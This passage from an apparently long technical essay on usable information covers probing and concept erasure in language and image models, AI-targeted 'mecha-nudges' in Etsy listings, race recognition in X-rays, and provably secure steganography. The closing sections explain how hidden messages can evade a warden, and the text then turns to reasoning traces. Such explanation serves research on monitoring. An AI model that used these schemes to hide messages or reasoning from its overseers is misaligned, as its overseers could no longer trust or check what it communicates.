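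They also criticise V-entropy for limiting only the time a decoder takes to make predictions, not the time needed to find it. Their own estimates count training time, but their definition of epiplexity also leaves out the time needed to find the best program. If a sender keeps reusing one secret key, that program can have the key built in, as can the best decoder in a predictive family. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly criticises epiplexity as a static quantity that leaves out the irreversible costs of learning in a finite time.

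Other responses concern how to apply the measure. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" for both the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the structure of its environment, and the program length defined above. The first requires a known description of the environment, so the paper recommends the second when none is available. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. The experiment with rule 54 suggests that the learner would also need enough time to run that code. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) finds both estimation methods unsuitable as direct training targets, because neither naturally gives a signal that takes little compute to obtain for each batch of examples.

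The choice between these measures depends on what an investigator wants to know:

| Question | Measure | Limit on the observer |
|---|---|---|
| How much can these decoders gain from a message? | V-information | The set of decoders |
| How much does a message improve a decision? | Loss-based entropy | The available acts and their costs |
| Can anyone tell this source from a more random one? | Computational entropy | The time a test can take |
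| How many bits do the labels cost, including learning? | Online description length | The learning method and the number of examples |
| How much does a message help after this much data? | Bayesian mutual information | The prior and the data seen so far |
| How much structure is there to learn? | Epiplexity | The time a program can take |

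## What do probes reveal about a network's internal representations?

Probing is a way to find out what a neural network's internal states contain. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, that people can't read directly. To probe a layer, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, such as words whose part of speech is known, and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the layer's numbers. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe predicts well on new examples, researchers usually infer that the representation encodes the labelled property.

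### The probing puzzle

The data processing inequality implies that no layer of a network can have more mutual information with a word's part of speech than the input sentence has. In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and co-authors argued that probes estimate this mutual information, which left it unclear what anyone could learn from them.

In 2021, Pimentel and Cotterell responded that the earlier analysis had considered only the limit of unlimited data, where a pre-trained network has no advantage over the raw sentence. They proposed using Bayesian mutual information instead. In another response that year, Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probes estimate V-information rather than mutual information. Here V is the set of probes the researcher allows, and V-information measures how usable the network has made a property for simple decoders. For example, a layer that adds the product of the two fair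 bits to its input has done the multiplication that a logistic regression probe can't do.

The choice of V, the family of probes allowed, is a hypothesis about the form in which a network encodes a property. A linear probe, for example, tests whether a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to predict the property. Researchers disagree about how powerful probes should be. A complex probe may learn to compute the property itself, in which case its success reveals little about the network. But a simple probe may miss a property that the network encodes in a more complicated way. V-information doesn't settle this disagreement, but it means a probing result is incomplete unless it states which family was used.

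### What a layer adds to the words

A word's identity usually determines its part of speech, so a probe can do well without any information about context. Researchers therefore often subtract the score of a baseline, such as a fixed list of numbers for each word, from the layer's score. But suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only of ambiguous words, such as "run". Ambiguous words are fairly rare, so the layer would score lower than the baseline, even though it has the information that the baseline lacks.

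Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing to solve this problem. One probe receives the baseline B and the layer R together, and the other receives B with zeros in place of R. The two methods estimate different quantities:

Subtraction: I<sub>V</sub>(R→Y) − I<sub>V</sub>(B→Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y|B) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|R)

Conditional probing: I<sub>V</sub>(R→Y|B) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y|B) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|B,R)

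They used linear probes to test both methods on ELMo and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019. ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, served as the baseline. The model has two further layers that use context. The table gives the results for ELMo in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
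| Part of speech, finer tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The second layer has 0.04 bits less information about the 17 tags than the first when measured by subtraction, but only 0.02 bits less when measured by conditional probing. The conditional value exceeds the subtraction value by H<sub>V</sub>(Y|R) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|B,R), which is the information that the word's identity would add for a decoder that already has the layer. This amount is 0.02 bits in the first layer and 0.04 in the second, so half of the decline measured by subtraction is information that the input layer already provided. In theory this amount can't be negative, so it must be an estimation error that the conditional value for sentiment in the first layer is lower than the subtraction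 value.

In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers after its input layer, information about part of speech declined in the later layers when measured by subtraction. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the word itself declined, while information that depends on context lasted much deeper into the network. Conditioning also made the results for grammatical relations more similar across layers, but it did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

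### Information that a network does not use

A probe may extract information that the network never uses. Lasri and colleagues tested this on BERT with sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". They hid the verb and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". The verb must agree with the singular "boy" rather than the plural "keys".

Linear probes could extract the number of visible nouns and verbs almost perfectly from every layer. At the position of the hidden verb, they extracted nothing from the input layer and nearly everything from the middle layers onward. To find out whether BERT used this information, the researchers removed it and observed the effect. If a linear probe has the weights θ, the part of a representation r that affects its prediction lies along θ, and subtracting that part gives

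r′ = r − θ(θ·r)/‖θ‖²

The researchers trained a linear probe to extract grammatical number from BERT's representation, removed the information the probe used, and repeated both steps until linear probes could no longer extract number. They then passed the altered representation through BERT's remaining layers. BERT's accuracy fell when they removed number from the noun in the earlier layers or from the hidden verb in the last few layers. BERT therefore uses a linear encoding of number.

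BERT does not use every encoding that a probe can find. Removing the directions that probes had learned from verbs did no harm at the noun, and removing those learned from nouns did almost no harm at the hidden verb. Probes trained on nouns and verbs together could read the grammatical number of both almost perfectly, but removing their directions harmed BERT at the noun and had little effect at the hidden verb. High V-information at a layer therefore does not show that the network relies on what the probe found.

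Interventions can also show how information moves through a network. In BERT, a word's representation takes in information from other words through attention. Preventing the hidden verb from attending to the noun reduced accuracy by about 10%, while preventing every word from attending to the noun reduced it by up to 40%. Much of the information about grammatical number must therefore reach the verb through other words.

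### Hiding an attribute from one family of decoders

Researchers also remove information from representations to hide it. In fair representation learning, a network turns data about people into features that should be useful for some decision without revealing a sensitive attribute. A common method trains the network against an adversary that tries to predict the attribute from the features.

Xu and colleagues showed that this method minimises V-information, where V is the adversary's family. The V-entropy of the attribute without the features is fixed, so any increase in the adversary's lowest loss reduces the V-information by the same amount. Their experiment on three datasets tested whether the method also hides the attribute from other families. The sensitive attribute was gender in census data, age in German credit records, and a combination of age and gender in health records. The researchers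 trained features against each of three decoder families, then attacked them with all three. One family predicted a person's attribute from those of people with similar features, and the others were neural networks with two and three layers. Each family usually extracted the least from features trained against itself.

In one case, the groups looked evenly mixed in a plot of features trained against the first family, but a two-layer network still recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.857. The AUC is the chance that a decoder scores a random person with the attribute higher than a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

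### What linear erasure guarantees

Training against an adversary can't guarantee that information is hidden even from decoders in the adversary's own family, because training may not find the best decoder in that family. For linear decoders, *LEACE* (2023) proves an exact guarantee. No linear decoder can predict the group better than a constant forecast, under any convex loss, if and only if all groups have the same average representation. Log loss is convex, so the V-information about the group is zero for linear decoders when these averages are equal.

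One half of the proof uses the convexity of the loss. A linear decoder's average score for a group is its score for the group's average representation. By convexity, the decoder's average loss on the group is at least the loss from giving every member that average score. If all groups have the same average representation, they also have the same average score, so a constant forecast with that score does at least as well as the decoder.

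In the example of two fair bits, the matching pairs (00 and 11) average to (½, ½), and so do the differing pairs (01 and 10). The theorem therefore gives the earlier result for logistic regression without calculating any losses, but it places no limit on decoders that can multiply the bits.

The erasure method, LEACE, makes the group averages equal with the smallest possible change to the data. It first rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the directions in which the group averages differ and reverses the rescaling. With two groups, it removes at most one direction.

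After LEACE was used to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the profession classifier was retrained on the erased representations. LEACE makes the average representation the same for men and women overall, but not necessarily within each profession.

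Because LEACE removes so little, it is also useful for testing what a network uses. The researchers erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. The iterative method that Lasri and colleagues used removed 360 of 768 dimensions in 20 rounds without fully erasing the property, and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11. The layer where a property seems to matter most can therefore depend on the erasure method.

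Erasing information about part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model, raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect, so the model relied heavily on this information. In two other models, the loss rose above 3 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting text using only how common each piece is. Losing part-of-speech information can't fully explain this, so the erasure must also have disrupted the models in other ways, which makes the size of the effect harder to interpret.

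### What nonlinear decoders recover

Linear erasure can leave nearly all of an attribute available to other decoders. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows this with a toy example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four image models using photographs of celebrities. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. The table gives the average AUC for recovering the sensitive attribute after LEACE.

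| Decoder | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

Linear decoders do slightly better than chance on new people because LEACE equalises the averages of a sample, and the population averages may still differ a little. The first row is exactly 0.5 by construction, so an auditor who trains a linear probe on the erased data and finds that it performs at chance has learned nothing about how well the attribute is hidden.

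### When the attribute is related to the task

Erasing a sensitive attribute from a representation is harder when the attribute is related to the representation's purpose. A study by He and colleagues considered a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In their data, 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

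Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, regardless of whether they have a tube. Patients with a tube then average 0.88 and the others 0.11. LEACE has to remove this difference of 0.77. After that, the score can remain useful for diagnosis only if its average differs between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. The general result, proved by He and colleagues, is that if the task and the attribute are related and the representation keeps a linear signal about the task, a linear decoder can recover some information about the attribute, either across all examples or among those with the same task label.

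They therefore proposed a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. The table gives AUCs for one medical image model. The first two rows use either a linear decoder or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| Prediction | Unaltered | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
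| Collapsed lung, linear decoder | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attack still predicted a tube with an AUC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the representations reveal more than the diagnosis does. An auditor who looked only at all patients together might miss this, because the attack without the diagnosis reached an AUC of 0.804, while the diagnosis alone reaches 0.886. Like conditional V-information, the comparison within a diagnosis measures what the representation adds for a decoder that already has the diagnosis. The new method left about as much of this information as LEACE did, but it preserved far more of the linear decoder's ability to detect a collapsed lung.

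Another published method, which subtracts the overall difference between the groups' averages, made the problem worse. Part of that difference is due to diagnosis, so subtracting it pushes apart patients who have the same diagnosis but differ in whether they have a tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUC for predicting the tube was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the unaltered representations.

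A representation that is independent of an attribute may still reveal it to someone with other information. He and colleagues note that this happens when the task and the attribute are independent fair bits and the representation records only whether the two bits differ. Anyone who knows the task bit can then infer the attribute.

### Erasure against every decoder

If a representation is independent of an attribute, its V-information about that attribute is zero for every decoder family, as long as the decoder has no other relevant information. Nonlinear erasure aims for this independence. Some earlier methods computed many nonlinear features of a representation and then erased the attribute linearly from those features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against decoders that are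 linear in the same features. A decoder that combines the features nonlinearly may still recover the attribute.

Their method, Obliviator, instead reduces a measure of dependence built from the covariances between many smooth functions of the representation and of the attribute. With suitable functions, this measure is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. Because the method works in stages, the researchers could track how much usefulness the representation lost as the attribute became harder to recover. At every level of erasure they tested, the representation stayed more useful for the task than it did with earlier methods. The loss was smaller for representations from more capable language models, which separate different kinds of information more clearly.

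Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which nonlinear erasure is perfect. An encoder turns the original representation X into an erased one, Z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct X from Z and the attribute C. Suppose the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C. Once C is known, X and Z then determine each other, so

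H(X|C) = H(Z|C) = H(Z) = I(X;Z)

The second step holds because Z and C are independent, and the last holds because X determines Z. The erased representation therefore keeps all the information in X that C does not provide, and no decoder can recover C from it.

These conditions are hard to meet in practice. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the representation, but gender and profession, for example, are not independent. Training also uses a finite sample and may reach neither perfect reconstruction nor independence. Simai and colleagues nevertheless achieved a better balance between hiding gender and predicting profession than Obliviator did. They note that a failed attack on earlier methods doesn't show whether an attribute is gone or only harder to recover. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes another method, with which recovery became steadily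 harder as the erased representation kept fewer dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions also left less room for other information.

There may be no general solution. *LEACE* points out that a representation could contain an attribute in encrypted form, and conjectures that erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it. If so, an investigator without the key could neither find an encrypted attribute nor remove it without destroying other information, while a decoder with the key could read it.

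### Comparing whole representations

Probes test one property at a time. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) compare whole representations by asking what one adds for a decoder that already has the other. They consider whether one representation can replace another for a particular task, and whether a decoder can reconstruct one from the other.

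Researchers test replacement by stitching. They connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and train a small connecting layer, the stitcher. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the two representations and Y the target. If L₂ is the second network's own loss and L₁₂ is the lowest loss that any allowed stitcher can reach, Almudévar and Ortega prove that

I<sub>V</sub>(Z₂→Y|Z₁) = max(0, L₁₂ − L₂)

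Here V consists of the second network's later layers, with or without a stitcher in front of them. If the stitched network does at least as well as the original, Z₂ adds nothing for a decoder in V that already has Z₁.

Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as the stitcher, but the output may lack information that the input had. In experiments on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers, stitching often worked much better in one direction. The researchers therefore use the worse of the two directions as their measure of similarity. Calculating it from accuracy is a weakness, because two networks can be equally accurate while classifying different images correctly.

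Reconstruction uses Gaussian predictors with a fixed variance, as in the earlier regression example, so the similarity score is R². The score is again taken from the worse of the two directions.

The score depends on the family of predictors. Suppose one representation is a number X drawn from a standard normal distribution and the other is X³. R² is 0.6 in both directions with linear predictors, and 1 with predictors that can compute cubes and cube roots. In the experiments, the score was lowest when the predictors could only rotate a representation, higher when they could also rescale it, and highest when they could use any linear function with a constant. This order held for every pair, as it must, because each family contains the previous one.

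Standard measures of similarity appear to assume particular families of decoders without stating them. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares which inputs two networks represent similarly. Its values closely followed the scores for reconstructing one representation from the other by rotation and rescaling (R² = 0.937). The correlation was slightly weaker for representational similarity analysis (R² = 0.912) and much weaker for SVCCA (R² = 0.650). These results cover only networks without convolutional layers, and a close correlation doesn't prove that the measures are equivalent. But they suggest that a low CKA score may mean only that rotation and rescaling can't match two representations, although a more flexible decoder could.

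When each representation could reconstruct the other almost perfectly, stitching nearly always preserved at least 95% of the original accuracy. It often preserved that much even when reconstruction was poor, because two networks can share the information a task needs while differing in everything else. Stitching also worked better on easier tasks. With the same representations, similarity was almost always higher for sorting images into 20 broad categories than into the 100 narrower ones they contained. The researchers compared only image classifiers of the same general type, so these results may not apply to language models.

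## How much can machines extract from a text or image that people cannot?

People are decoders too, so if a person and a model read the same message and predict the same target, the difference in their V-information measures how much more one can extract than the other. The person's V-information is hard to estimate because researchers can't train one copy of a person with the message and another without it.

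In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) define machine-usable information as the V-information for a family M of machine decoders, and human-usable information as the V-information for a family H of human decoders. They use both to study how online text changes once AI agents start making choices for people, such as which products to recommend. In behavioural economics, a nudge is a change in how options appear that influences people's choices without removing options or changing incentives. Placing healthy food at eye level is an example. Frey and Ethayarajh call the equivalent for AI agents a mecha-nudge.

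Let X be the original text, τ(X) the changed text, Z<sub>M</sub> the machine's decision and A<sub>H</sub> the person's decision. The change is a mecha-nudge if

I<sub>M</sub>(τ(X)→Z<sub>M</sub>) > I<sub>M</sub>(X→Z<sub>M</sub>)

I<sub>H</sub>(τ(X)→A<sub>H</sub>) ≥ I<sub>H</sub>(X→A<sub>H</sub>) − ε

where ε is the largest tolerable loss of human-usable information. Intent doesn't matter, so a seller who copies a successful product description can produce a mecha-nudge by accident. The machine also need not choose the product more often. A change that makes poor products easier to reject counts as well.

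### How predictable a machine's choices became on Etsy

Frey and Ethayarajh looked for mecha-nudges on Etsy, an online marketplace where independent sellers write their own product listings. Their data covered 1.06 million listings from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 and 5 million from after it. They sampled roughly 500,000 listings from each period and gave the title and description of each to GPT-5-mini, a stand-in for the basic version of ChatGPT that most consumers use. They told the model to answer "select" or "pass" and to select only exceptional items.

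The researchers then discarded listings until each period had equal numbers of the two answers, which left about 154,000 earlier listings and 45,000 later ones. For each period, they fine-tuned one copy of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict GPT-5-mini's answer from the listing and another to predict it from an empty input. The average PVI on held-out listings was 0.645 bits before ChatGPT's release and 0.788 bits after. Because the two answers were equally common, a listing could provide at most 1 bit. The average could therefore have risen by 0.355 bits, and it rose by 0.143, or 40% of that.

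The timing fits the idea that sellers adapted to AI. In the years before the release, machine-usable information stayed close to its July to September 2022 level. It was 0.110 bits above that level in the first half of 2023, 0.054 bits above a year later, and 0.120 bits above in the first half of 2025. Frey and Ethayarajh connect the second rise to ChatGPT Search, which came out in October 2024 and could read current listings.

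The overall rise remained when two other models made the choices (0.117 and 0.122 bits) and when two others predicted them (0.096 and 0.166 bits). It was 0.117 bits after they controlled for price, reviews, ratings and discounts. When one of the alternative models made the choices, the rise was 0.290 bits for clothing but close to zero for art and collectibles, where buyers may object to AI.

Two placebo tests checked for other explanations:

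| Comparison | Change in machine-usable information |
|---|---|
| Etsy listings from after ChatGPT's release and from before it | 0.143 bits |
| Earlier Etsy listings after and before GPT-5-mini rewrote them | 0.019 bits |
| Drug labels from after ChatGPT's release and from before it | 0.003 bits |

Rewriting the listings made only a small difference, which suggests that GPT-5-mini's choices are not easier to predict just because an AI wrote the text. A commercial detector also classified fewer than 4% of the later listings as mostly AI-written. Drug labels follow official templates, so their writers have little freedom to adapt them to AI. The estimates for drug labels did not rise, which is evidence against a general trend or a fault in the method that would inflate every later estimate.

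Neither test rules out a change in what people sell on Etsy. If later sellers offered more products that were either clearly exceptional or clearly ordinary, GPT-5-mini's choices would become easier to predict even if sellers presented their products the same way as before. The rewriting test makes this explanation more plausible, because rewriting listings under instructions to make them more appealing while keeping the facts added only 0.019 bits. Much of the 0.143 bits may therefore come from the products themselves or from the facts that sellers disclose. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that their data are observational and can't show that ChatGPT caused the rise.

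They also compared machine-usable information with the number of reviews, a rough measure of sales. Among listings that the machine selected, each additional bit was associated with 25% fewer reviews before ChatGPT's release and 82% more after it. The 82% difference fell to 15.5% when they compared listings from the same seller and adjusted for the listings' age, so much of the association probably reflects differences between sellers and in how long listings had been collecting reviews.

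### What the 0.143 bits measure

Balancing the two answers keeps their frequencies from affecting the comparison, but the resulting estimates don't describe typical listings. If the researchers kept every listing with the rarer answer, that answer made up about 15% of the earlier sample and 4.5% of the later one before balancing. The entropy of GPT-5-mini's answer would then be 0.62 bits in the earlier sample and 0.26 bits in the later one, so later listings could provide at most 0.26 bits about that answer on average.

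Suppose, for illustration, that each listing gives the smaller model a signal that is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is correct. Error rates of 6.7% before ChatGPT's release and 3.4% after would reproduce the two balanced estimates. With the answers at their original frequencies, the same signals would provide 0.37 bits before the release and 0.17 bits after. Machine-usable information in typical listings may therefore have fallen while the balanced estimate rose.

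The result also depends on using a small model to predict a larger one. If GPT-5-mini always gives the same answer to the same listing, a family that includes GPT-5-mini can predict every answer. The balanced listings would then provide the full bit in both periods, so there would be no rise. The 0.143-bit rise therefore measures how much easier it became for a smaller model to learn GPT-5-mini's choices. Sample size is unlikely to explain the rise, because the later models had less than a third as many training examples, and fewer examples would normally lower the estimate.

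A rise in predictability also doesn't show that the listings became more persuasive. Frey and Ethayarajh deleted individual words and measured how well the smaller model predicted the original choices. Its predictions got worse without "scarce", which often appeared in selected listings, and without "junk", which often appeared in rejected ones. They improved without some flattering words, such as "radiance".

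### How people estimated their own predictability

To estimate the change in human-usable information, Frey and Ethayarajh recruited 689 people online. Each person read 20 listings, ten from each period, and said whether the product appealed to them, using a pair of words they had chosen, such as "buy" and "skip". Participants then estimated the probability that a hypothetical guesser could predict their choice from the listing and a few facts about them, such as their country, language and device. For an estimate of p, the researchers recorded a log loss of −log₂ p.

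In a second question, the researchers asked for the probability that the guesser would be wrong. The two answers should add up to 100%, and the researchers excluded anyone whose total exceeded 110% on more than a fifth of the listings. For the remaining 525 people, the average loss was 0.891 bits for earlier listings and 0.906 bits for later ones. Human-usable information therefore changed by −0.015 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014.

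This calculation covers only the loss with the listing. Frey and Ethayarajh thought it unrealistic to ask people how predictable their choices would be without a listing, so they assumed that the loss without one had stayed the same. They support this assumption by citing stable spending and repeat purchases on Etsy. It also fits the survey, in which about 36% of choices were positive in both periods.

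A more serious problem is that respondents already knew their choices when they gave their estimates. In the prediction game, log loss encourages honesty because a confident forecaster may be wrong. Here, someone who always answered 100% would have had no loss, and no actual guesser checked the estimates. The comparison between periods is more reliable than either average because each person rated listings from both periods, so any constant overconfidence would cancel out.

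The estimates also suggest that the listings held little human-usable information even in the earlier period. A guesser who knew only that 36% of choices were positive would have an average loss of 0.943 bits. Subtracting people's average loss with the listing from that figure gives about 0.05 bits of human-usable information in the earlier period and 0.04 bits in the later one. This calculation is rough because it takes people's estimates at face value. If it is approximately right, the lower end of the confidence interval would mean that most of the human-usable information had disappeared. A decline of 0.015 bits is over a quarter of the original 0.05 bits, though it is small compared with the machine's rise of 0.143 bits.

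The 0.645 bits for machines and 0.05 bits for people measure information about different targets, so they do not show that machines extract more from a listing. The machine's target is the choice of one model following one set of instructions, while the human target is the choices of hundreds of people with different tastes. A description of a mug may give every reader all the information they want about it without revealing which of them like mugs. The study therefore compares two changes over time, each measured on its own target.

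To measure a gap, researchers would need to give both readers the same target, such as whether the product sold within a month. Comparing a suspected decoder, the Receiver, with a trusted one, the Sentinel, also requires a shared target.

### Which scans help which observers

Medical imaging has natural questions on which to compare people and machines, such as whether a scan contains a lesion. Engineers in the field already distinguish an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of an image, from more limited ones. In *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) proposed judging images by their V-information about a medical question, where V represents a particular type of observer.

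The researchers started with brain scans of 1,113 healthy adults and added small bright spots to some of them to imitate lesions. They then simulated a cheaper, weaker scanner by removing fine detail and adding noise, and used a neural network to try to restore the degraded scans to their original quality. They used other neural networks, with two to six processing modules, as observers to detect whether a spot was present.

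At the lower of two noise levels, restoration raised the scans' score on a common measure of similarity to the original from 0.432 to 0.893, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet in one setting at that noise level, restoration helped only the observers with fewer than four modules. More powerful observers detected the spot better in the noisy scans than in the restored ones.

By the data processing inequality, restoration can't add mutual information about the spot, and it may remove some by smoothing away faint traces. A weak observer still benefits because restoration does some of the computation that the observer can't. A strong observer can handle the noise itself, so restoration mainly hurts it by removing information. The best image for a person may therefore differ from the best image for a machine. In a harder task, where the scan could contain zero, one or two spots, weak observers did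 better with restored scans, and the strongest observers did about equally well with either version.

V-information closely tracked the AUC until observers ranked nearly all scans correctly. The AUC then stopped improving, while V-information continued to rise. Lu and colleagues attribute this difference to V-information's sensitivity to confidence. In one example with three possible answers, accuracy rose only from 0.96 to 0.97 between two stages of training, while V-information rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

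However, some of the continued rise may come from overfitting. The researchers calculated V-information on the training scans but measured AUC and accuracy on separate test scans, and larger networks can memorise more of their training data. They did not test human readers. They suggest future work could build families of decoders that imitate clinicians, using eye-tracking data or expert annotations.

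### Recognising a patient's race from an X-ray

The best-known case in which machines seem to extract information that experts can't comes from Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, their AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and the chest X-ray networks still did well on images from other hospitals. Radiologists generally believed the task was almost impossible.

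The researchers tested several possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks also performed well when the researchers filtered out the broad structures in an image, leaving only fine texture. The radiologists on the team could not tell that some of these filtered images were X-rays.

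Gichoya and colleagues reported no test of radiologists on the same images, so their results alone don't measure the gap between machines and people. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They asked three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience in chest imaging, to identify sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays balanced by those attributes. They also trained linear probes on the internal representation of CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without demographic labels.

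| Attribute | AUC of the linear probe | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.92 | Relatively good |
| Aged 18 to 40 | 0.94 | Much worse than for sex |
| Black | 0.78 | Barely better than chance |

Here the images and the target are the same for both readers, so this is much stronger evidence of a gap than the Etsy study. The size of the gap is less certain. The probe learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists received no training in the task. V-information depends on the best decoder in a family, and some radiologists might improve considerably after seeing a few thousand labelled X-rays. The radiologists also had to choose one category for each image without giving a degree of confidence, which tends to lower the AUC. Only three radiologists were tested, which is a small sample.

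The choice of machine decoder also matters. The probe's AUC of 0.78 is far below the 0.98 that Gichoya and colleagues reached for Black patients with a network trained specifically to recognise race in X-rays from the same collection. The test images were different, but linear probes are also a much smaller family of decoders than whole networks, and CheXzero was not trained to make race easy to extract.

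Researchers still disagree about what the networks detect. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that describes differences between two sets of medical images. They conclude that models distinguish racial groups by how hospitals recorded the images, not by anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarises other work that supports this conclusion. The patient's position relative to the X-ray machine contributes a great deal to the models' predictions, and models can identify race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their locations.

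This explanation is not settled. RadDiff's first answer was right only 47% of the time on pairs of image sets whose main difference radiologists had confirmed. Gichoya and colleagues had also found that networks still recognised race when all the images came from one hospital location or one type of equipment, though position could still vary within those images. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a 2026 review, still describes the networks' method as unexplained.

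If the pixel counts are enough, part of the gap may be easy to close. People are poor at judging the exact distribution of greys in an image, but software can chart it. The comparison with radiologists therefore applies to people who look at an X-ray without such tools and don't know what to look for.

A model that can identify race may not use it for diagnosis, just as BERT did not use every encoding of grammatical number that a probe could find. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero's rate of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' rate did, and they suggest that the demographic information the model encodes may explain this. When they added a patient's group to the model's prompt, the differences shrank for some conditions but not for others, so the cause is still uncertain.

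## How can hidden content be measured by comparing two readers?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a secret message inside one that looks innocent. Unlike encryption, which conceals only a message's content, it conceals that there is a secret at all. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, dates its scientific study to 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. A warden reads every letter between them and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a code, so they need letters that look ordinary to him but reveal the plan to each other.

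*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a simple example from work on verifying a nuclear test ban. A host carries encrypted messages between a sender and a receiver. The encryption prevents the host from forging messages, and the host has a decryption key to check that each message contains only what everyone agreed. But the sender secretly has two encryption keys that turn the same message into different ciphertexts, both of which decrypt to that message. The sender uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The receiver decrypts the message, encrypts it again with each key and sees which ciphertext matches, while the host decrypts it and finds only the message it expected.

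A host with unlimited computing power could decrypt every possible ciphertext and discover that each message has two ciphertexts. Simmons showed that for a real host, detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher. The hidden bit is therefore usable information for the receiver but not for such a host.

### Hiding among innocent messages

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defined the security of such a scheme by how closely its messages resemble innocent ones. Let P₀ be the distribution of innocent messages and P₁ the distribution of messages with hidden content. In the form that Anwar and colleagues use, a scheme is ε-secure if

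KL(P₁ ‖ P₀) ≤ ε

If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and the scheme is perfectly secure, so no test of the messages alone can do better than guessing.

Suppose a prisoner has always randomly ended half his letters with "Yours" and half with "Regards". He now uses "Yours" for a hidden 1 and "Regards" for a hidden 0. If 90% of his hidden bits are 1, the divergence of his new endings from his old ones is 0.53 bits, and a warden who knows his habits may become suspicious. If he first encrypts each bit with a one-time pad, both endings remain equally likely and the divergence is zero.

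Cachin's definition allows the warden unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues require only that no feasible test can distinguish messages with hidden content from innocent ones. In one of their schemes, the prisoners share the key to a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible message, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a bit, a prisoner draws innocent messages until the function assigns that bit to one of them, then sends that message unchanged. Hopper and colleagues proved that this scheme is secure if one-way functions exist and innocent messages vary enough.

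The prisoners and the warden in this scheme need only samples from P₀, not a formula for it. Hopper and colleagues point out that many sources of innocent messages, such as a person or a camera pointed at a complex scene, have distributions that no one has described. The proof assumes a perfect supply of independent samples, which a person may be unable to provide.

### Why reasoning traces have no reference distribution

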